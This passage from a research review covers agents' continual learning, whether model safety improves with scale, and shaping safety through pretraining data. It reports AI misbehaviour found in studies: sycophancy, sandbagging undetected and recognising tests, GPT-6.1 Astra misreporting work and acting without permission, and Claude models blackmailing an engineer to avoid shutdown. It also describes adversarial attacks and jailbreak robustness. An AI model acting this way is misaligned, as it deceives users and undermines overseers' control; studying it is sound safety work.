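Both benchmarks contain tasks designed to reward learning, but agents also do a lot of unrelated work in one session, where earlier tasks may not help or may get in the way. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) had agents do up to 40 tasks in a row from existing personal-assistant and programming tests, without clearing the session. Compared with doing each task in a separate session, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less than two percentage points on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9.

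An agent can become less reliable even when its average success rate barely changes. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4's average success rate fell by only 0.2 points in the long session, but its pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three attempts, fell by 7.6 points.

The agents used 20% to 60% fewer output tokens because they reused what they already had, but this reuse also caused some of the errors. One agent saved a script that fetched at most 130 of a user's contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether the user had more. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind of script to write, so differences in task difficulty might explain part of the gap.

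Performance worsened when Froger and colleagues raised the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million on the programming tasks, which let the agents keep far more of their history. GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its separate runs, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 below and DeepSeek 15.1 below. A much smaller window on the assistant tasks also hurt performance, because the agents kept having to rebuild what the summaries had dropped.

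Targeted training helped more, but a long history still did more harm than good on programming tasks. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on groups of six tasks, starting each group partway through a long session. They rewarded each task for its own result and for the results of the tasks after it. On programming, which this training did not include, the model scored 6.0 points lower in a long session than in separate runs. The gap was 21.9 points for a model trained on the same kind of data one task at a time. The training also taught the model to check its work more, and it ran tests 2.7 times per task instead of about 1.1.

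### Do stronger models learn more?

In Continual Learning Bench, stronger models did not gain more from experience than weaker ones, which suggests that learning from experience does not come with general ability. Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the larger Opus 4.7, although the margins of error overlap. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, compared with 6.2% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in machine-learning research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes to build the best predictive model they could for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout a series, while another started each problem afresh. Qin and colleagues measured the final score on each problem and the average of the best score so far over the 30 minutes. An agent that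 goes from 0 to 80 after 6 minutes and stays there averages 64, while one that takes 15 minutes to reach 80 averages 40.

| Model | Final score, starting afresh | Change in final score with experience | Change in average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

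Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better results. Averaged over the five agents, experience gave a lead of 24 points a quarter of the way to the deadline, but only 1.2 points at the deadline. The strongest models had less to gain because they did well without experience. On these short problems, a better model helped more than experience did, since Sonnet 4.6 with experience scored only about 78, less than Opus 5 scored without it.

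Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the memories mattered by giving agents written lessons from related or unrelated problems. Both kinds improved the final results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts compared with no lessons, so some of the apparent learning may come from general advice about how to work. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

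AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, also uses controlled series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. Qin and colleagues cite it for the claim that keeping experience does not always help.

The best evidence that newer models learn more from experience comes from a board game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure wilderness game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. Each model plays ten times and keeps notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. To measure learning, Epoch subtracts the score the same model gets when allowed only two games. In July 2026, the differences were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch also observed that better models took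 better notes.

This is consistent with the other results, because even a strong model has plenty to learn in the game, which is often not true of a 30-minute modelling problem. Still, agents learned little more over 18 rounds than over ten. An outside audit found that their notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch chose not to make the models reorganise their notes, since it wanted to measure whether they would do so themselves.

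As with the reasoning tests on released models, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale, and developers may have trained some of the newer models specifically for long sessions.

### How much does the gap matter?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that learning from experience matters a great deal. In an essay that June, Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. A model can pick up an editor's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends. Patel compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Patel expected that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point, and gave even odds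 that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that companies were paying to train models in advance on particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if models were close to learning like people.

The opposing view is that long context and good memory are enough, because a model that can learn within a session only needs a way to carry the lesson forward. The Allen Institute team drew a similar conclusion from CLIN. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said it was plausible that better continual learning would build on in-context learning. He also argued that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than learning was holding models back in most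 useful work.

The evidence since then fits a middle position. Memory outside the parameters works for facts about a database or the layout of a codebase, and the board game results show that it can also support some strategy. But a million tokens of history made agents less accurate, and no test has lasted close to the six months that Patel imagined a video editor spending on the job.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations from its own experience. Continual Learning Bench can't test whether they are right, because it has not yet evaluated any system that changes its parameters as it works.

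In November 2026, Patel sharply shortened the forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack learning abilities they need on the job, which limits their productivity, and says of GPT-6 that "it can't be my video editor".

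Patel's view of AI research changed. The field has many goals that a computer can measure, such as the loss on text the model has not trained on, and models have advanced very quickly in mathematics, where a computer can also check the results. Models might therefore automate much of AI research without first learning on the job, and that research could then produce systems that do learn on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, made almost the same argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay. If Patel and Kokotajlo are right, continual learning may arrive soon after automated research, and the lack of it would delay the automation of ordinary jobs much more than it delays AI research.

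## Do models become safer as they grow?

Agents that work for hours without supervision need to be safe as well as capable. Whether larger models are safer depends on what "safe" means, because researchers use the word for at least five kinds of behaviour and scale affects them differently.

### Five meanings of "safe"

A truthful model does not state falsehoods, and a non-toxic one does not produce insults, threats or slurs. A model resists manipulation if it keeps following its instructions despite hostile text from a user or a web page. It refuses harmful requests if it declines when someone openly asks for help with a crime. It stays within its authorised task if it does what the user asked and checks before taking steps the user has not approved.

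A model can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another. For example, a chatbot that never produces a slur may still tell users flattering falsehoods, and an agent that refuses every criminal request may still delete files without permission.

Small models can look safe because they can't do much. A model that can't write working code is no help with a cyberattack, even if it never refuses. If harmful answers become more common as models grow, the cause may be greater ability, fewer refusals or both.

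### Larger models repeated more misconceptions

The best-known evidence that scale can make a model less safe comes from TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

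If language models imitate their training text, larger models should repeat the web's popular errors more often, because they predict web text better. On ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, larger models did better than small ones.

Two features of the test made small models look better by comparison. Lin, Hilton and Evans dropped many questions that the largest version of GPT-3 answered correctly, so the test was especially hard for that model. They also counted "I have no comment" as truthful, which rewarded models that gave empty answers. But a multiple-choice version, which did not allow empty answers, showed the same trend.

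Larger models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they more often chose answers the user would agree with. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models a short biography of a user with clear opinions, followed by that user's question about a disputed subject. With 52 billion parameters, over 90% of the model's answers matched the user's view on questions about philosophy and language research. Training on human feedback did not remove the habit. Either pretraining or human feedback could plausibly produce it, since predicting text well involves inferring a speaker's opinions from context, and people tend to reward answers they agree with.

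### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Also in 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that targeted training could substantially change a model's behaviour. To make InstructGPT, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written. They then trained a second model on the contractors' rankings of answers and used its scores as rewards for reinforcement learning.

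On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training the larger InstructGPT with human feedback took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

People can prefer a model that is not safer in every way. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but more when instructed to be toxic. Its training had mainly taught it to do what users asked, which is safe only if they ask for safe things.

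### Which safety scores rise with general ability

By 2024, enough models had been released to look for broader patterns. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. A developer could present a higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety when the model had only become more capable.

They tested 24 base models, which had only been through pretraining, and 22 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. They collected each model's scores on a set of ability benchmarks, including MMLU, in a matrix A with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. They then calculated

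$$s = Av, \qquad r = \rho(s, b)$$

Here v is a list of benchmark weights, which are larger for benchmarks whose results agree most with the others (formally, the leading eigenvector of the benchmarks' correlation matrix). The list s uses these weights to give each model a single ability score, and b lists the models' results on a safety benchmark, where higher means safer. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if ranking the models by ability and by safety gives the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

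The single ability score captured 72% of the variation in benchmark results among base models and 71% among chat models. Its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96, so it closely tracked scale.

Among chat models, the correlation between capability and TruthfulQA score was 0.83, so more capable models gave more truthful answers, reversing the old trend. Ren and colleagues suggest that the questions may have leaked into later training text, or that more capable models may be better at telling facts from human falsehoods. The correlation for flattery was −0.73, which means that more capable chat models still flattered more.

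These are some of the results for both kinds of model:

| What a high score means | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval 2) | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Refuses requests about cybercrime (HarmBench) | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Refuses to produce misinformation (HarmBench) | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Avoids stereotypes when a question lacks the facts to answer it (BBQ) | 0.25 | 0.29 |
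| Writes secure code on request (CyberSecEval 2) | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.86 | −0.87 |

More capable base models gave more harmful help. The further training of chat models mostly weakened this trend, and reversed it on one test of refusing to help with cyberattacks. However, the tendency of more capable models to write insecure code was stronger among chat models. The last row shows only that knowledge of dangerous subjects increases with general knowledge. It does not measure how models behave.

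The results on bias were mixed. When a passage contained the answer to a question, more capable base models were much better at using it instead of relying on a stereotype, with a correlation of 0.9. Ren and colleagues contrast this with the view that larger models are more biased, for which they cite Bender and colleagues. When the passage did not contain the answer, capability helped much less.

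Ren and colleagues propose judging a safety method by whether it makes safety rise with scale. For example, they credit human-feedback training with making toxicity fall as models grow, which had been hard to achieve with pretraining and plain instruction tuning. They base this on earlier work, not their own measurements. The test is still useful because a method that fails on small models can pass it by succeeding on large ones.

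These correlations can't show that scale caused the changes, because developers of the most capable chat models may also have done the most safety training. A high rank correlation means that more capable models tend to be safer than weaker ones, but even the most capable may not be safe enough.

### Size and resistance to manipulation

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of size from that of safety training by doing most of the training themselves. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of these to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. They then used a program to search for extra text that would make a model answer wrongly.

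The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of items a model had classified correctly that it got wrong after the attack. They left out items the model already got wrong so that low ability isn't mistaken for low robustness.

For models not trained against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. In the Qwen2.5 family, greater size gave some protection on two of the four classification tasks.

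The team then trained the models against the attack in rounds:

1. The program attacks the current version of the model and adds 200 attacked examples to a pool.
2. It trains the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary ones.
3. It saves the model and starts again.

On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. On spam, this training used only a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute and cut the success rate of an attack of a given strength from 50% to under 10%. Making the model more than 50 times as large had not helped on the same task.

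Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness, but they needed more compute because each example takes more compute to train on in a larger model. If a model ten times as large needs half as many examples, its training still requires about five times as much compute. A larger model is therefore an advantage when examples of new attacks are scarce, but a disadvantage when compute is limited.

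Larger models were also better at applying what they had learned to a slightly different attack. In training, the hostile text always came at the end of the input. When the team moved it a little earlier, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the team moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably safe.

At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, the attacker gained an advantage when attacker and defender both doubled their compute. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and they think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. The largest model in this comparison had 6.7 billion parameters, so projecting the trend to today's models means extrapolating far beyond the sizes they tested.

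Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether models refuse harmful requests, a very different task from sorting film reviews. They used the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already had safety training. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 56% of harmful requests and the largest refused 98%. Under attack, the larger models were again more robust. The team thinks this is because larger models learn more from safety training, but their experiments did not vary the chat models' safety training.

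In an earlier study with similar results, Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022) asked people to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to provoke if they had been trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, while other kinds of model showed no clear trend with size. Howe and colleagues point out that three sizes are too few to establish a trend with confidence.

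Neither model family isolates the effect of raw web text, because Pythia was trained on a curated set of sources and larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Howe and colleagues suspect that this synthetic text is one reason size made less difference in Qwen2.5.

### What a capable model brings to safety training

The best argument that scale makes models safer is that a model has to understand a rule before it can follow it. For example, a developer might want a model to explain how a poison affects the body but not how to give it to someone unnoticed. A weak model may only learn to refuse every question about poisons. A stronger model can tell a worried parent from a would-be murderer more often, so the same safety training can teach it a more precise rule.

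There is good evidence that models' understanding of human values grows with scale. *Safetywashing* found a correlation of 0.80 between chat models' general ability and their scores on ETHICS, a set of questions about moral judgements. The correlation was also high among base models, so models can learn a good deal about human values from pretraining alone. But ETHICS only tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, and a model that can do this may still behave badly.

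GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows that a developer can improve the safety of a very capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused more of both. Astra's resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and other outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% at the new one.

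OpenAI credits targeted work for these gains. It used an automated attacker to train the model to resist hidden instructions, and its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes better behaviour in agent tasks to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater ability may have made this training more effective, but the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from that of training.

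Greater ability also makes safety harder to measure. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so without detection. The newsletter Transformer points out that Astra also often recognises when it is being tested and might behave well for that reason. A model's safety scores could then rise as it gets better at spotting tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

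### A more capable model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company made the statement after a report in The Wall Street Journal (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

That report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), describes the model as better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

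The case Jain described is enough to refute the idea that each more capable model is safer in every respect. It also shows why the separate meanings of "safer" matter, because the problems involved honesty and authorisation, which a test of refusals would miss.

The case can't show that scale caused the problem. The two models came out within weeks of each other and may not have differed in size. Different post-training could explain the change, since rewarding a model for finishing long tasks might teach it to carry on when it should stop and ask. This explanation is a guess. The decision also isn't evidence of how often capable models fail such tests. Zeff says major developers rarely drop a release over safety, and developers have less reason to announce failures they fix quietly.

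OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that this makes the tests less trustworthy, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That follows if models behave better when they recognise a test, but signs of recognition alone don't show that they do.

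By OpenAI's own tests, its models became safer with GPT-6 Astra, less safe in two respects with GPT-6.1 Astra, and roughly as safe as GPT-6 Astra again with GPT-6.2 Astra, all within three months. Their general abilities mostly kept growing during that time, so greater ability did not reliably show whether a model was safer than the one before it.

Outside testing also showed that refusals can change greatly while a model's size stays the same. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release with OpenAI's outer filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse, although earlier models had usually refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.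 Both variants were built on the same underlying model, so the difference came from the safeguards OpenAI had added to it.

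## Can safe behaviour be taught through the pretraining data?

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining, like those SecureBio tested, can also be removed. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can keep training it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Several teams have therefore tried to make the underlying model safer by changing its pretraining data, either removing harmful text or adding useful text.

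### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removing text from the pretraining data works best when the aim is to keep a model ignorant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. A program searched every document for terms from a specialist list and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. The strict filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

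It is hard to show that a model doesn't know something, because a model can sometimes pick the right answer from the way the options are written. On the standard four-option test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their overall performance in unrelated subjects did not drop.

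*Safetywashing* found that knowledge useful for cyberattacks rises closely with general ability. But the filtered models show that, in biology at least, a developer can separate hazardous knowledge from general ability by choosing the training data.

The filtered models also resisted relearning what had been removed, even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activity. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid this safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

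A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information in its input. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstract with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. They also tried to teach the model false biology, but this often raised its test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

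### Why removing abuse can backfire

Filtering is less suited to teaching good conduct. A model can refuse to help grow a virus without having learned how, but it can hardly avoid insults that it can't identify. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text but worse at identifying it. Filtering for general quality also made the model worse at identifying toxic text, but more likely to produce it.

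In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model with a poor grasp of toxicity is harder to correct later. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan that made up as much as 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

Their main method, steering, leaves the parameters unchanged. The researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic text from harmless text, and push the activations away from it while the model writes. This does little damage only if the direction for toxicity is distinct from the directions for other features. They measure the overlap of feature i with the others as

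$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a vector of length 1 that gives a feature's direction. If the overlap is 0.9, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.9 units along some unrelated feature. In a toy network with more features than dimensions, the rarest features in the training data overlapped most with others. Making them more common reduced the overlap.

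The language models followed the same pattern. The table shows how toxic their continuations of provocative prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. DPO is a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers to make a model prefer the better one.

| Share of 4chan text | No correction | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

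The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before these corrections and less toxic after each of them. It was also less toxic after supervised fine-tuning, but by under two points. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ordinary predictions more than the clean model's, so the 2.6 makes it look better than it was. The fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under weak steering and the clean model under medium steering (28.3). The 4chan model was then both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text.

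Steering became less effective when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. They also started with unusually clean data, whereas ordinary web text already contains some abuse. The result is a good reason not to equate well-chosen data with clean data, but it doesn't justify using whatever the web provides, because the benefit depended on how much toxic text the model was trained on and on the correction that followed.

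### Rewriting harmful pages

A developer can also keep what is informative in a harmful page and change how the page presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this for models with 1.7 billion parameters:

1. Two classifiers score each web page for harm, from 0 to 5, and the page gets the higher of the two scores.
2. A language model rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. It turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
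3. From pages with scores of 4 or 5, it writes dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why.
4. It turns these dialogues into articles about the moral question involved.
5. A program scatters a warning tag through text that is still unsafe. When the finished model writes, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the tag.

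After pretraining, the team gave every model the same kind of fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Almost all harmful requests then failed, whatever the pretraining had been. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models again, this time on school mathematics, and repeated the test:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
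| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral articles added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tags and guided search added as well | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it, which fits the 4chan results. Removing many pages may also have hurt in other ways. The "ordinary" data was a selected mixture of educational pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, so none of the rows represents raw web text.

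The last step changes how the model writes as well as what it learned, so the fall from 20% to 8% isn't due to data alone. Maini and colleagues also report that a model trained with the tags only in fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, and they conclude that the tags must come early. But that model had standard pretraining, without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles, so the comparison can't show how much the timing of the tags mattered.

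### Teaching a model what to expect of AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. If a model imitates its training text, a prompt to act as an AI assistant might bring out the behaviour people expect from a dangerous machine. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The rare-pattern argument supports the same concern, because the web has few detailed accounts of an AI that has the chance to misbehave and declines.

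Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with four main models of 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and changed only the text about AI. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of pretraining documents, and repeated other text to fill the gap. For two others, they kept the web text and added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the total. One set described AI systems that misbehave in high-stakes situations, and the other described systems that behave well, often after considering and rejecting misbehaviour.

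The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to comply. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar material about AI safety, and Tice and colleagues had written documents about the situations in them. They held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

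The table gives the misalignment rates, including those of two versions trained on the synthetic documents only in an extra billion-token stage after mid-training. The last two columns give the rates after identical post-training, with the models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text about AI | Before post-training | Before, held-out questions | After post-training | After, held-out questions |
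|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Adding good examples lowered the rate from 45% to 9%, while removing discussion of AI lowered it only to 31%. Most of the difference survived post-training. The good examples also worked on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular situations. Adding them only at the end of pretraining took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens and gave nearly the same result after post-training. Trying the method this way takes far less compute, because a developer can apply it to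 an existing model.

### What a rate of 45% means

With two options per question, a model that understood nothing would score about 50%. A model that guessed on 90% of the questions and chose the good action on the other 10% would score about 45%. The web-trained model also had the strongest tendency of any model to favour an option because of its position in the list. Tice and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so a model that chose by position would score near 50%. The 45% may therefore mean only that ordinary web text gives a model no clear idea of what an AI should do, and it doesn't show that the text makes a model hostile.

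The model with bad examples throughout scored 51%, also close to chance, and did no worse than the baseline on held-out questions. The version that added bad examples at the end is the best evidence that they can do harm. Its rate was 74%, well above chance, and its rate of 68% on held-out questions shows that the effect generalised.

Unexpectedly, after post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining behaved badly 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline, which had seen none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. The model given bad examples at the end of pretraining did not benefit and stayed worse than the baseline. The effect of bad examples therefore depended on when the model saw them, for reasons nobody has established.

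The baseline was also weak. The team gave the same test, with the same prompt, to the chat versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two public models with 7 billion parameters that had not been through this treatment. They scored 7.7% and 13.3%, about as well as the model given good examples. These models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, but a developer can evidently reach a low rate on this test by other means. The experiment's post-training focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and did not target the deception and power-seeking that the questions cover.

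Tice and colleagues report that ability fell by no more than 4 percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks, but some individual scores fell further. With examples of good behaviour throughout training, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Adding the examples only at the end of training avoided most of these losses but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. The team trained each model once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

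"As found on the web" also needs a qualification, because the web text came from DataComp-LM and a classifier had already selected it. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of selected data, and a baseline model trained on raw web text might have behaved differently. Still, the experiment shows that changing 1% of the text changed the answers a great deal at the one model size tested.

### From multiple choice to agents

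OpenAI repeated the experiment on a stronger model, with more realistic tests, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It did three runs with a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, one run added about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another added as many tokens of bad examples, and the third added neither. All three models then received the same training in mathematics, programming and other reasoning. None received safety training, which might have masked the effect of the documents.

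On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than among Tice and colleagues' models, and all three scored much better. In conversation, the good and bad examples had similar effects on most tests, and the models trained on them did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The bad examples worked better than the good ones on one test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models acted as agents, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

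OpenAI's researchers suggest that any discussion of AI safety may make the subject more prominent for the model, so that later training teaches good behaviour more easily. This would explain why stories of good and bad AI had similar effects. They also warn that the documents might have made the models better at recognising when they are being tested.

OpenAI's smaller differences might mean that adding a rare kind of text helps less as models grow, but the two experiments also differed in the amount of synthetic text and in the training that followed. OpenAI fine-tuned on the documents without mixing in ordinary text, and tried only one collection of them.

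Three months later, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reported broad improvements from rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations. Reinforcement learning, as well as pretraining data, can therefore produce good behaviour outside the situations used in training.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Most of the documents described what an AI did, but a model might generalise better from the reasons for doing it. Anthropic tested this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios. In one, the model read company emails and learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

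Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of answers and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with an AI that behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with an AI that also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
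| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

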